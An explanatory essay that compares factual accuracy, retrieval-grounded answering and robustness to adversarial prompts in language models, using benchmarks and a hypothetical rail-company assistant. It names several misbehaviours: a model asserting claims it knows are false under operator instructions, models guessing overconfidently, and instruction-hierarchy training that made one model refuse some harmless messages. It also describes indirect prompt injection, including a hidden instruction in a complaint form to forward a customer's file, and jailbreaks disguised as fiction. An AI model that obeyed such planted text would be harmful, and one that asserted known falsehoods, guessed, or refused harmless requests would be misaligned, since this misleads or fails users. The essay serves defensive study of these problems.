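# Factual accuracy, use of retrieved documents and resistance to adversarial prompts in large language models: how far they go together

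## The three abilities and how they are measured

A large language model is a program, trained on very large amounts of text, that answers questions and follows written instructions. Companies use these models to build customer service desks, legal search tools and medical help lines. Most of these products need a model that gets facts right, uses the documents the company supplies, and still works properly when users are mistaken or, less often, try to make it fail. Researchers usually test these abilities separately, each with its own benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with rules for scoring the answers.

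A rail company that wants an assistant for its passengers might choose a model near the top of a factual accuracy leaderboard, connect it to the company's timetables and refund rules, and open it to the public. The leaderboard score comes from a test in which the model had no documents and nobody tried to mislead it. How much the company can infer from that score about its assistant depends first on what the score for each ability measures, and then on whether models that do well on one ability tend to do well on the others.

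### Short factual questions from memory

Parametric knowledge is what a model can recall from its trained weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Closed-book questions, which the model must answer without documents or a search engine, test this knowledge. The best-known such test is SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in October 2024. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) describe how they built it in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*. Hired writers produced 4,326 questions, each with a single answer that would not change over time, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. A second person answered each question without seeing the first answer, and the question was kept only if the two matched. The writers also checked each question against four responses from OpenAI's own models and dropped it unless at least one response was wrong, so the set is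 hard by design. Much of it is also obscure. OpenAI estimated in *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024) that about 3% of the questions were faulty.

A year later, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) cut the set to 1,000 questions in *SimpleQA Verified*. The original was repetitive, with 119 questions about the founding of Colombian municipalities, for example. They removed near-duplicates, rebalanced the topics and types of answer, and corrected or dropped questions on which sources disagreed. These changes made the test easier, so they also discarded questions that three leading models all got right, which brought average scores back almost to where they had been. They tested every model without tools because models that can search the web get nearly all of these questions right. For the rail company, this means that a wide gap between two models on this test may nearly close once both can look things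 up, at least for facts that are easy to find by searching.

Another language model compares each response with the reference answer and marks it correct, incorrect or not attempted. For a question about which Dutch player scored from open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup, "Wout Weghorst" is correct and "Virgil van Dijk" is incorrect. Under the original rules, a response that names both men is also incorrect. "I don't know" counts as not attempted, which is generally called abstention. Haas and colleagues changed the rules so that a list of candidates counts as not attempted unless the model settles on one. They also gave numerical answers an explicit margin, so a response need not match a figure such as 8,282 United Nations volunteers exactly.

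Write *c* for the number of correct answers, *i* for incorrect ones and *n* for questions not attempted. Overall accuracy is *c*/(*c*+*i*+*n*). Accuracy given an attempt is *c*/(*c*+*i*). The F-score is the harmonic mean of the two:

$$F = \frac{2}{\frac{c+i+n}{c}+\frac{c+i}{c}} = \frac{2c}{2c+2i+n}$$

The F-score is a harmonic mean, which lies closer to the lower of its two inputs, so a model cannot get a high F-score by answering only the few questions that are easy for it. For a model with 72.87% correct overall and 73.37% correct when it attempts an answer, the F-score is 2 × 72.87 × 73.37 / (72.87 + 73.37), or 73.12. The three figures are close because this model attempts more than 99% of the questions. They would be further apart for a model that often abstained.

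| | Rarely abstains | Often abstains |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 72.87% | 50% |
| Incorrect | 26.45% | 5% |
| Not attempted | 0.68% | 45% |
| Accuracy given an attempt | 73.37% | 90.91% |
| F-score | 73.12 | 64.52 |
| Hallucination rate | 97.5% | 10% |

The hallucination rate in the last row is the share of wrong answers among all the questions that the model did not answer correctly. It shows what a model does when it lacks the answer, and the model with the better F-score does very badly on it. Which model suits the rail company depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. To account for this, Wei and colleagues suggest a score that gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for abstaining, and deducts *p* points for a wrong answer. In the invented pair, the cautious model scores higher once *p* exceeds about 1.07. At *p* = 9, a model must get at least 90% of its attempts right to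 avoid a negative score, and none of the models they tested in 2024 came close to that.

The F-score also rewards guessing. Wei and colleagues, who credit the point to the researcher Adam Kalai, prove that a guess with a better than even chance of being right always raises the expected score. By the same formula, the exact break-even chance is lower, at *c*/(2*c*+2*i*+*n*+1), which is roughly half the model's current F-score. A model with an F-score of 73 gains from any guess with a chance above about 37%. Tuning a model to raise its F-score therefore encourages it to answer even when it is more likely to be wrong than right.

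GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had similar F-scores in the 2024 results (38.4 and 35.0), but GPT-4o gave wrong answers to 60.8% of the questions and Claude to 36.1%. Haas and colleagues found the reverse pattern on SimpleQA Verified. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 were right about equally often when they attempted an answer (53.8% and 54.1%), but their F-scores were 52.3 and 28.3 because Claude attempted only 35.5% of the questions. We cannot tell from these figures how many of the other questions Claude could have answered.

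How often a model abstains also depends heavily on the prompt. The research group Epoch AI runs the benchmark itself and reports plain accuracy instead of the F-score. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* page, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of the questions when given no further instructions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 64%, against 2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In August 2026 the group began adding a short instruction that a wrong answer carries no penalty and that the model should give its best guess. Models had declined 15% of questions on average, and this fell to under 1%. Two published scores on the benchmark may therefore come from quite different test conditions. The instructions that the rail company's engineers write will also make its assistant abstain more or less often.

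The best F-score in the 2025 paper was 55.6, for Gemini 2.5 Pro. When Google DeepMind (2025) announced FACTS, a broader set of factuality tests, it reported that accuracy had risen from 54.5% with that model to 72.1% with Gemini 3 Pro. Claude Mythos Preview answered 70.2% correctly, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a digest of Anthropic's system card (the test report that accompanies a model) from April 2026. Both models now have successors. Giving more correct answers does not always raise a model's net score. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reports that Mythos 5.1 abstained less on closed-book questions than Mythos 5 did. It gave more correct answers but also more incorrect ones, and its net score was slightly lower, within the margin of error.

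The score is a limited measure even of plain recall. OpenAI's researchers left open whether models that give good short answers also give good long ones. In *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) used 600 queries to ask 16 models the same factual questions, once alone and once inside a more complex request. Models that gave a fact correctly on its own often failed to give it in the longer answer. Accuracy varied with a question's position in the request, and runs of right or wrong answers tended to continue. A passenger's message that asks four things is closer to the complex request than to a question asked alone.

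### How a document-based answer comes about

The model is unlikely to have reliably memorized the rail company's refund rules, so the engineers use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A RAG system finds documents relevant to a question and puts them in the model's input before it answers. The engineers first cut the company's documents into passages and index them. When a passenger writes that her train was 40 minutes late and asks whether she is owed a refund, five steps follow, and each can go wrong.

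1. **Query.** Software turns her message into a search query, sometimes by having a language model rewrite it. If she mentioned her ticket type two messages earlier, the rewritten query may omit it.
2. **Retriever.** A search program compares the query with the stored passages, by shared words, by similarity of meaning, or by both. The rule may be missing from the collection, or it may speak of "delay compensation" in language that a search for "money back" does not match.
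3. **Ranked passages.** The retriever sorts what it found and keeps the top few. Last year's rule can rank above this year's, and a passage in eleventh place is lost if the system keeps ten.
4. **Prompt.** The software pastes the passages, the question and the company's instructions into a single input. A passage may have lost the heading that restricted it to season tickets, or the one useful paragraph may sit among nine useless ones.
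5. **Answer.** The model writes its reply. It can misread the passage, merge two rules, fall back on something it remembers about another railway, or answer confidently when none of the passages contains the answer.

Parametric knowledge can affect only the steps that a language model performs, which are writing the answer and perhaps rewriting the query. The other steps are search engineering. A test of the whole system measures all five steps together, so researchers who want to learn about the model give different models the same passages.

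They then often grade the answer for grounding, meaning whether the supplied documents support it. A grounded answer can still be wrong, as when an assistant faithfully repeats last year's refund rule from an old document. If it ignored that document and recalled the current rule from training, its answer would be right but ungrounded. So a well-informed model can use its knowledge to check a document, but it can also substitute that knowledge for the document's content when it should not.

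### Five kinds of adversarial input

Researchers use "adversarial" for at least five things, and results on one of them often pass for results on the rest.

The mildest kind of adversarial prompt rewords a question, or adds a typo or an irrelevant detail, without changing the right answer. *Google Launches 'Humanity's First Exam' to Test AI Reliability* (Levytam, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind test from November 2026 that checks whether models answer simple questions consistently across retries and slight variations. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the best model got 92.4% of easy questions right every time. Even without an adversary, then, that model gets about one easy question in thirteen wrong at least once.

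A false premise is a false claim that the user's question asserts or takes for granted. For example, a passenger might ask how to claim a refund "since refunds start at 15 minutes" when the company pays them only for delays of at least 30 minutes. A helpful answer corrects the error before explaining the claim form. Misleading context is text in the input documents that points to a wrong answer, whether an attacker planted it or the retriever accidentally picked up an outdated leaflet.

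When a prompt uses altered wording, a false premise or misleading context, an examiner can mark the response against a fact, and knowing that fact plausibly helps the model. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a document, web page or tool result that the model should read only as data. For example, a complaint form might contain white text on a white background that tells any AI system reading it to forward the customer's file to an outside address. The model then has to work out whose instructions count, which factual knowledge does not settle. A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model give help that its training taught it to refuse, for example by wrapping a dangerous request in a piece of fiction. The model may know the requested information, and complying is harmful because of that knowledge.

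Misleading context and injection are easy to confuse because both can arrive through the retriever, even on the same page. A planted page might contain the false claim that refunds start at 15 minutes, which is misleading context, or an instruction for the assistant to announce that refunds start at 15 minutes, which is an injection. A model could catch the false claim if it has learned the actual rule. It could resist the injection without any knowledge of refunds, by treating retrieved text as information rather than instructions.

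To measure resistance to false documents, researchers typically count how often the model adopts the false answer. For injections and jailbreaks, they report the attack success rate, which is the share of attempted attacks that achieve the attacker's aim, so lower is better. Because this rate depends on the attacks as well as the model, weak attacks can make a vulnerable model look safe, and rates from different attack sets are not comparable.

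A model can also do well on one of these tests and less well on another. Mythos 5.1, whose closed-book score was level with its predecessor's, was the most robust model Anthropic had tested on an external benchmark of indirect prompt injection. But it gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. It was also more willing to assert claims it knew to be false when an operator's standing instructions called for them and it judged the harm to be low. These results come from one developer's account of one release, so they cannot establish a general pattern, but they do show that robustness is not a single quantity for that model.

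### Comparing models and comparing questions

"Does knowledge protect a model?" can mean two things, and studies that seem to disagree are sometimes answering different ones.

A researcher can compare a few dozen models by measuring each one's closed-book accuracy and its resistance to, say, false documents, then checking whether the more accurate models resist more. This is a correlation across models. She can also compare questions within one model. She sorts them into facts that the model gets right from memory and facts that it does not, attaches a false document to every question, and checks whether the model resists more often on the facts it knows. In the invented figures below, a model "resists" if it does not repeat the document's false answer. The figures show that either result can occur without the other.

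| Model | Facts it knows | Resists on known facts | Resists on unknown facts | Resists overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 80% | 30% | 50% |
| B | 60% | 70% | 20% | 50% |
| C | 80% | 60% | 10% | 50% |
| D | 40% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| E | 60% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| F | 80% | 70% | 70% | 70% |

In each of models A, B and C, knowing a fact raises resistance by 50 percentage points. Yet the best-informed of the three resists no more than the worst-informed, because the models that know more also defer more to documents in general, and the two effects cancel. Developers could produce this pattern by training their larger models more heavily to follow supplied text. Across models D, E and F, knowledge and resistance correlate perfectly, although knowing a particular fact makes no difference to resistance in any of them. Some other factor rises with knowledge in these models, perhaps the amount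 of training against manipulation that newer models receive.

Both designs have a weakness. Across models, a correlation with factual accuracy may only reflect general ability, because nearly everything improves together from one generation to the next. Researchers can try to remove that influence with a capability score, a single number computed from a model's results on many ordinary benchmarks, but a few dozen models, many of them closely related and from the same laboratory, provide little data for this adjustment. Within one model, known facts tend to be famous facts. The model may resist a forged document about a famous fact simply because the document looks less believable or contradicts more of the surrounding information.

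It is also hard to determine what a model knows. A single correct answer may be luck. Wei and colleagues asked a model the same question 100 times and found that the more often its most frequent answer recurred, the more likely that answer was to be right, so repetition gives a finer measure than one attempt. A wrong answer may mean that the model never stored the fact, or that it stored the fact but failed to recall it. Calderon and Yona (2026), in *Empty shelves or lost keys?*, point out that accuracy scores don't distinguish between the two. Failed recall appears to be common. Dickson (2026), in *Frontier models can recover up to 65% of facts*, reports from the same research that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the tested facts but failed to recall about a third without extra reasoning. A model could therefore still retrieve many facts that a study classes as "unknown" while it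 reads a false document and reasons about it. If so, the study would understate how much stored knowledge helps.

The rail company's engineers need the two comparisons for different decisions. While they are choosing a model, they need evidence across models to learn whether paying more for a better-informed one would also get them a more resistant one. Once they have chosen, they can use evidence from within that model to judge on which topics they can expect it to notice a bad document. They can't sort injected instructions and jailbreaks by whether the model knows the answer, because these attacks don't depend on a factual answer. For these, the engineers have to rely on comparisons between models, or on experiments that change one model's training and measure the attack success rate before and after.

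## The view that factual knowledge supports the other two abilities

On this view, a model with more factual knowledge will also make better use of documents and be harder to mislead, because both abilities depend on that knowledge. Suppose a cleaner at the rail company's depot asks the assistant whether he can save time by adding acidic descaler to the bleach he uses on carriage toilets. His question is worded like any other about cleaning, so the assistant needs to have learned that the mixture gives off chlorine gas in order to warn him.

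The model also needs factual knowledge to object to false documents and loaded questions. If the system retrieves a page claiming that the two products are safe together, or the cleaner asks how long to leave the mixture "since it's harmless", the model can object only if it already knows that the mixture is dangerous. Reading the page closely won't help if the page is consistent and well written. Knowledge also helps the model use true documents. A safety sheet may warn against mixing "hypochlorite solutions" with acids without mentioning bleach, and the model can apply the warning only if it knows that household bleach is a hypochlorite solution.

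The way models are trained gives a further reason to expect the three abilities to go together. Developers have mostly made models more knowledgeable by training larger ones on more text, which also improves reading and judgment. A high factual score would then be a good sign about the other two abilities even if knowledge itself did not contribute to them. Which explanation is right matters for improving a model, though not for choosing between finished ones. Supplying missing facts should make a model safer if knowledge itself protects it, but might have no effect if the abilities only share a cause.

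### Chinese SafetyQA

*Chinese SafetyQA* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) examines all three abilities. It tests 38 models of the 2024 generation on short questions about law, ethics and security, and smaller groups of models on retrieval, self-correction and questions with a hidden harmful intent. Most of the team worked at Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models. They had noticed that models on the Chinese market sometimes produced unlawful or unethical content, and they blamed the models' poor understanding of the rules. They argue that ordinary attack tests can't easily confirm this diagnosis. One prompt often combines several risks and kinds of attack, so when a model fails, it's unclear which knowledge it lacked.

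The benchmark has 2,000 questions, each in a short-answer and a multiple-choice version. One asks for the natural host of the SARS virus (the Chinese horseshoe bat), another for the ransomware that spread through a particular Windows vulnerability (WannaCry). About 30% of the questions concern technical security knowledge, 28% law and regulation, and 23% prejudice and discrimination. All the questions are harmless, and some have only a loose connection with safety. For example, one asks which historical figure a certain insult originally referred to, and knowing the answer would do little to help a model handle abuse.

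GPT-4o wrote the questions from web pages and expert notes and graded the answers. On a sample of 140 questions, its grades agreed with those of three human experts more than 98% of the time. To keep the benchmark hard, the team dropped every question that four leading models (o1-preview, Qwen-Max, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) all answered correctly.

OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasons at length before it answers, came first with an F-score of 73.1. Qwen-Max followed with 63.5 and ByteDance's Doubao-pro-32k with 63.1, and no other model reached the pass mark of 60. GPT-4o scored 59.4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 57.0 and the small Qwen2.5-3B 28.5. Within a family, larger models did better. The scores of six Qwen2.5 models, from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters (trained weights), rose with each increase in size: 22.2, 28.5, 40.8, 50.8, 53.4 and 58.7. Llama 3.1 went from 16.9 with 8 billion parameters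 to 41.1 with 70 billion. Tan and colleagues attribute this to the larger models' greater capacity to memorize.

A model's size doesn't determine which facts it has learned, though. GPT-4 scored 62.0 on security and only 40.9 on Chinese law and regulation, while Qwen-Max scored 56.3 and 62.9. The reasoning model o1-mini had an even wider gap, scoring 61.4 on security and 35.6 on law, so its extra reasoning evidently didn't make up for laws it had never learned. If knowledge protects a model, it must be knowledge of the relevant subject, so the rail company could learn little from a general factual score about whether an assistant will identify a hazard specific to railways.

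The models also almost never abstained. GPT-4o declined to answer 0.3% of the questions and got 40.4% wrong, a hallucination rate of over 99%. Even Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which gave far fewer wrong answers than GPT-4o on SimpleQA, declined only 0.45% of these questions and got 42.7% wrong.

### Retrieval and second thoughts

For the retrieval experiment, the team ran each of seven models without documents, with a search before every answer, and with a search only when the model requested one. In the third setup, the team prompted the model to answer if it could and otherwise to return search keywords, and allowed one search per question.

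Searching every time raised accuracy, although by less than on general-knowledge benchmarks. It helped small models most, with Qwen2.5-3B gaining more than Qwen2.5-72B. The gaps between models therefore shrank, as one would expect when weaker models have more wrong answers to correct. This evidence suggests that a company can partly make up for what a model doesn't know by giving it documents. That fits the idea that weaker models lack facts, but it also means that the better-informed models did not gain the most from retrieval.

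Letting the model decide when to search worked considerably worse. Tan and colleagues explain that overconfident models seldom asked. In an appendix table on confidence, GPT-4o asked for a search on 3.2% of questions and GPT-4o mini on 14.2%. These figures come from the multiple-choice version, so it would be misleading to set them beside the models' error rates on short answers. But the same table lets us estimate the right comparison. Without retrieval, GPT-4o's average confidence was 94.71% overall, 97.06% when it was right and 85.62% when it was wrong. If *x* is the share of questions it got right, then

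$$97.06x + 85.62(1-x) = 94.71$$

which gives an *x* of about 0.79. GPT-4o was therefore wrong on roughly 21% of the questions and asked for help on 3%. The same calculation puts GPT-4o mini's errors at about 28%, against requests on 14%. The less knowledgeable model asked more than four times as often, and it asked more often even in proportion to its errors. With a search before every question, the implied accuracy of the two models rises to about 90% and 84%.

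Models with more factual knowledge were evidently no better at recognizing which facts they lacked. When the team asked models to rate their confidence from 0 to 100, the ratings were usually high whether the answer was right or wrong, and answers rated above 50 were correct less often than the ratings implied. The view therefore needs a qualification when the model controls its own search tool. Knowledge helps a model judge what it finds, but a model won't search if it is wrongly confident that it already has the answer.

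Another experiment fits the view better. The team asked nine models to reconsider their answers to 500 of the questions. Accuracy rose by less than five points at best, and the two o1 models got worse. Models often replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. Tan and colleagues argue that these questions depend more on breadth of knowledge than on reasoning, and that a model can't discover an error in its training data by thinking harder. Reconsidering gave the models another chance to exercise judgment but no new facts, and it barely helped, while searching supplied new facts and did help.

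The multiple-choice results may also support this view. Models did much better when they could see the options than when they had to produce the answer themselves. The team compares this to having a word on the tip of one's tongue, and it resembles the finding that frontier models store many facts they fail to recall. Some of the improvement presumably comes from eliminating implausible options. But if the comparison is sound, a closed-book score could understate how much knowledge a model can use when a question involves a risk. The cleaner's question, for example, already names both bleach and descaler, so the model has to recognize a dangerous combination rather than recall one unprompted.

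### Does missing knowledge cap safety?

The most direct test of the view is in an appendix. Tan and colleagues built 336 questions, each with a hidden harmful intent, around basic facts from technical subjects. They report that current mainstream models lacked the knowledge behind about a quarter of the questions. If a model can recognize a risk only by knowing the relevant fact, they reasoned, it should fail all of those questions and score no more than 75 out of 100 for safety.

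The team tested seven models, and only Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Qwen-Max scored above 75. They concluded that missing knowledge significantly reduces a model's ability to recognize risks. They also reported that models with higher factual scores usually responded more safely, and that stronger models generally did better than weaker ones from the same series.

The argument is easier to assess in symbols. Let *a* be the share of safe responses on questions whose underlying facts the model knows, and *b* the share on questions whose facts it lacks. The safety score is then

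$$S = 75a + 25b$$

The ceiling of 75 follows only if *b* is zero. A score above 75 proves that *b* is not zero: a model with a score of 80 must have handled at least a fifth of the unfamiliar risks safely. A score below 75 is much less informative, because very different models can arrive at it. These invented models all score 70:

| Effect of knowledge | Safe when the model knows the fact | Safe when it does not | Safety score |
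|---|---|---|---|
| Decisive | 93.3% | 0% | 70 |
| Moderate | 80% | 40% | 70 |
| None | 70% | 70% | 70 |

Five scores at or below 75 therefore don't confirm that missing knowledge caused the failures. To show this, the team would have to report *a* and *b* separately for each model, but they give only a single score. They also don't explain how they established that the knowledge was missing. They treat the same quarter as missing for all seven models, although Qwen2.5-3B must lack much more than GPT-4o does. By the team's own logic, each model should have its own ceiling, and Qwen2.5-3B's should be far below 75.

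The value of *b* could also be well above zero, because a cautious model can respond safely without knowing the fact. If the cleaner asks about descaler and bleach, a model that has never learned about chlorine gas might still tell him not to mix cleaning products without checking the labels. It would say the same about two products that are safe to mix, which makes it less useful. A test that includes only questions with harmful intent doesn't measure this loss of usefulness, and a model that refused all 336 questions would presumably get full marks.

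The seven models' factual scores allow a rough check of this view. The 336 questions come from technical subjects, so the benchmark's security category is probably the closest measure of the relevant knowledge.

| Model | F-score, all questions | F-score, security questions | Safety score above 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Max | 63.5 | 56.3 | Yes |
| GPT-4o | 59.4 | 62.0 | No |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57.0 | 57.5 | Yes |
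| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 54.3 | 56.6 | No |
| GPT-4o mini | 39.3 | 42.7 | No |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 37.7 | 40.0 | No |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 28.5 | 24.4 | No |

The three small models all have lower factual scores and none passed 75 on safety, as the view predicts. The pattern disappears among the four larger models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed 75 and GPT-4o did not, although GPT-4o had the higher factual score. GPT-4o also scored higher on security questions than both models that passed. These gaps are too small to conclude much from, particularly because the difficulty filter removed questions that Claude and Qwen-Max had answered correctly, while GPT-4o was not used in the filtering. The four larger models seem to have about the same factual knowledge and still differ in safety.

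Tan and colleagues offer three explanations for the exceptions. Claude and Qwen-Max may have a more flexible framework of knowledge, they may be better at inferring a risk from related facts, or their developers may have trained them more rigorously for safety. The first two are compatible with the view, since a model that infers a danger from general chemistry is still using knowledge. If the third is correct, the view doesn't hold for these two models. Safety training could also explain why stronger models beat weaker ones in the same series, and the team lists more thorough safety training among the likely causes, along with more parameters and better data. The experiment can't show which of these explanations is correct.

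Later work by largely the same team makes the ceiling argument harder to defend. In *Beyond Safe Answers*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2025) examined models that write out their reasoning, and found that some answers look safe even though the model never properly identified the risk in its reasoning. They call this "superficial safety alignment" and reasonably treat it as a defect, since a model that is safe for the wrong reason may fail when the wording changes. But it also means that a model can give a safe response without recognizing the danger, which the ceiling argument rules out.

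In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora studied several open-weight reasoning models. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal state, to predict from the first step of the reasoning whether the model would refuse. Its AUROC was at least 0.85, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The decision is thus largely in place before the model has written out any analysis of the risk. The model may still have drawn on its knowledge to reach that decision, because it has read the whole request by then.

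*SafeRBench* (2025), a benchmark that scores models' reasoning as well as their answers, provides some evidence on the other side. Models that were better at identifying a user's intent gave much less risky answers, with a correlation of about −0.95. Recognizing intent therefore seems to matter, but it is not the same as knowing facts. Larger models were better at it only up to a point, after which excessive helpfulness began to undo the gain. For example, a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters frequently reinterpreted malicious goals as reasonable ones.

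The appendix experiment is also too small to establish a relationship across models. Tan and colleagues give no correlation coefficient, and with seven models a correlation has to exceed about 0.75 to be statistically significant by the usual test. Six of the seven models come from three developers, so they aren't really independent cases. The team also fixed the questions in advance, so the experiment doesn't test models against attackers who revise a question after it fails, as contestants do in the agent red-teaming competitions.

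A better test would use the same model throughout and vary the facts available to it. Researchers could put the missing fact in the prompt for half of the questions, without pointing out the danger, and see whether the model responds safely more often. They could also ask harmless questions on the same subjects to check whether the model had become better at distinguishing dangerous questions from harmless ones or merely more cautious.

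### General and specialized medical models

If knowledge of the subject protects a model, extra training on medical text should make it more reliable in medicine. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, compared seven general models with four medically specialized ones on seven tasks. They count any misleading medical content as a hallucination, so their figures measure something different from the hallucination rate defined earlier. The median share of hallucination-free responses was 76.6% for the general models and 51.3% for the medical models.

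One part of Med-HALT, a benchmark the team used, tests more than recall. The prompt presents a randomly chosen answer to a medical question as correct, and the model has to judge whether it is. A model needs the medical fact to do this, and it also has to contradict the suggestion when it is wrong, much as it would have to correct a user's false premise.

Kim and colleagues interpret the result as evidence that broad knowledge from large-scale training helps more than narrow specialization. This partly supports the view, because the more broadly trained models did better. It fits less well with the simpler claim that knowing more facts about a subject makes a model more dependable on that subject. The team also found that 64–72% of the remaining errors came from faulty reasoning rather than gaps in knowledge, so more medical facts would presumably have prevented only a minority of them.

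*Hallucination in Medical Imaging AI* (2026), a later analysis, reports that the medical models were slightly ahead in ordinary accuracy, at 88.7% against 85.2%, though the difference was not statistically significant. Yet the two groups were about 25 points apart on hallucination, a gap that a buyer looking only at accuracy would have missed. The proposed explanation is that fine-tuning (further training) on a narrow set of clinical texts gives a model strong prior assumptions about its input, while broader training leaves it better able to estimate its own uncertainty.

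That may well be right, but the two groups differ in more than breadth. In the first version of the study by Kim and colleagues, the general models included o3-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, while the medical ones included Meditron and MedAlpaca, which date from 2023. The general models were newer and had better reasoning training. To isolate the effect of specialization, researchers would need to train a general model further on medical text and compare it with the original.

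*MedHallu* (2025) removes one of these differences. It tests whether models can detect false answers to 10,000 medical questions. When the prompt supplied the relevant medical knowledge, general models could outperform medically fine-tuned ones. Since every model was given the same facts, the advantage must have come largely from how the general models used them. For the rail company, this suggests trying a strong general model with good railway documents before paying for one specially trained on railway text.

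## The views that the abilities are separate or in conflict

General models may have an advantage over medical ones because developers build the three abilities at different stages of training and from different data, which would allow a model to end up with almost any mixture of them.

Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text, mostly determines the model's factual knowledge. In post-training, developers give the model good answers to imitate (supervised fine-tuning) and then reward it for better answers over worse ones. This stage determines when the model abstains, how closely it keeps to documents and whose instructions it follows. Two companies could start from the same pretrained model, and one could sell an assistant that declines to answer whenever it is unsure while the other sells one that never declines. If this is right, the rail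 company can infer little from a closed-book score except how well pretraining went.

The best direct evidence comes from models' internal activity. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared pretrained and post-trained versions of small models, mainly Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. To locate a fact, they gave a model a false statement, such as "The city of Seattle is in France", and replaced pieces of its internal state, one at a time, with the matching pieces from when it processed a true statement about Paris. If a replacement pushed the model towards answering "true", that piece evidently carried the fact. The resulting maps for Llama before and after post-training had a correlation of at least 0.98 on all seven sets of statements. The pattern of activity that separates true statements from false ones also barely changed. The pattern behind refusals did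 change, and the pretrained model's version of it had little effect in the post-trained model.

This evidence covers only simple statements, and it shows where a model stores facts rather than how readily it uses them. Post-training also created some new representations of facts, so the division is not complete. Abstention, at least, seems largely independent of knowledge. When Epoch AI instructed models to give a best guess, they almost stopped abstaining, although the instruction cannot have taught them any facts.

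### Why grading rewards guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, explain why models so often answer when they don't know. Some errors start in pretraining, because facts such as birthdays follow no pattern and a model can't work them out from other facts. They argue that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a pretrained model will get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. Post-training could teach it to say "I don't know" in these cases. But developers tune their models to do well on benchmarks, most of which reward guessing by giving one point for a correct answer and nothing for either an error or an abstention.

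Suppose a model's best guess has a probability *q* of being right. Under accuracy-only grading, guessing earns *q* points on average and abstaining earns zero, so the model should always guess. Kalai and colleagues propose that test instructions state a confidence threshold *t* and deduct *t*/(1−*t*) points for each error. The expected score for guessing is then

$$q-(1-q)\frac{t}{1-t}=\frac{q-t}{1-t}$$

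This is positive only when *q* exceeds *t*. With a threshold of 50%, an error costs one point.

The hypothetical models below have identical knowledge. Each is certain of the correct answer to 60 of 100 questions and has a 25% chance of getting each of the other 40 right.

| | Always guesses | Abstains when unsure |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 70 | 60 |
| Incorrect | 30 | 0 |
| Not attempted | 0 | 40 |
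| Accuracy | 70% | 60% |
| Score if an error costs one point | 40 | 60 |
| Hallucination rate | 100% | 0% |

The model that guesses would score ten points higher on an accuracy leaderboard. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining.

The calculation proves that guessing raises a model's expected score under this kind of grading, but not that developers' training rewards copy the benchmarks. GPT-4's confidence did, however, match its accuracy better before reinforcement learning than after. The remedy, a new scoring rule, also requires a model to estimate its confidence accurately. The models in the Chinese SafetyQA tests were overconfident, which suggests that the rule might not be enough.

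### Training a model to rank instructions

Resistance to injected instructions is probably the clearest example of an ability that developers add after pretraining. In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI observed that models often gave a stranger's text the same priority as the developer's own instructions. They proposed ranking the developer's standing instructions (the system message) first, then the user's messages, then text from tools, such as web pages. The model should follow a lower-ranked instruction that fits with the higher ones, ignore one that conflicts with them, and refuse if it can't otherwise proceed. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to do this.

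1. **Compatible instructions.** A language model writes a request with several parts, such as a 20-line poem in Spanish, and splits it up. The team places the parts at different ranks and trains the model to answer as if it had received the whole request at once.
2. **Conflicting instructions.** A language model writes system messages with rules, such as never giving legal advice, and user messages that try to break them. The model learns to give the answer it would have given without the offending message, or to refuse.
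3. **Planted instructions.** A second model, which earns rewards for confusing the first, inserts instructions into search results. The correct response is the one that the model would give to the clean results.
4. **Fine-tuning.** The team trains one copy of the model on all these examples together with ordinary ones, and a comparison copy on the ordinary ones alone.

None of these steps is meant to teach the model facts about the world. Robustness rose by up to 63%, and by up to 34% on kinds of attack the team had left out of training, including jailbreaks. The two copies scored similarly on general tests, including the trivia test TriviaQA. However, the trained copy refused or ignored some harmless messages that looked like attacks.

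OpenAI later repeated the idea with a stronger attacker. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-5-Mini against an attacker model that tried out each attack on the current version of GPT-5-Mini and revised it before using it. Average robustness rose from 84.1% to 94.1%, and the score on an internal injection test rose from 0.44 to 1.00. The success rate of paid human attackers, who could keep revising their prompts, fell from 36.2% to 11.7% of tasks. The score on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, stayed at 0.83. The model did worse in ordinary conversation, where its win rate against OpenAI's older o1 fell from 0.71 to 0.66 and a measure of user preference fell from 0.46 to 0.40.

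Models trained on a few ranks of instructions don't automatically handle many. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the training to five ranks. According to *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026), GPT-5 scored above 99% on tests with two ranks, but GPT-5.4 scored only 39.4% on a benchmark with many, where the best model scored 42.7%. Larger Qwen 3.5 models did better than smaller ones on that benchmark, which suggests that general ability helps too.

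### How one ability could undermine another

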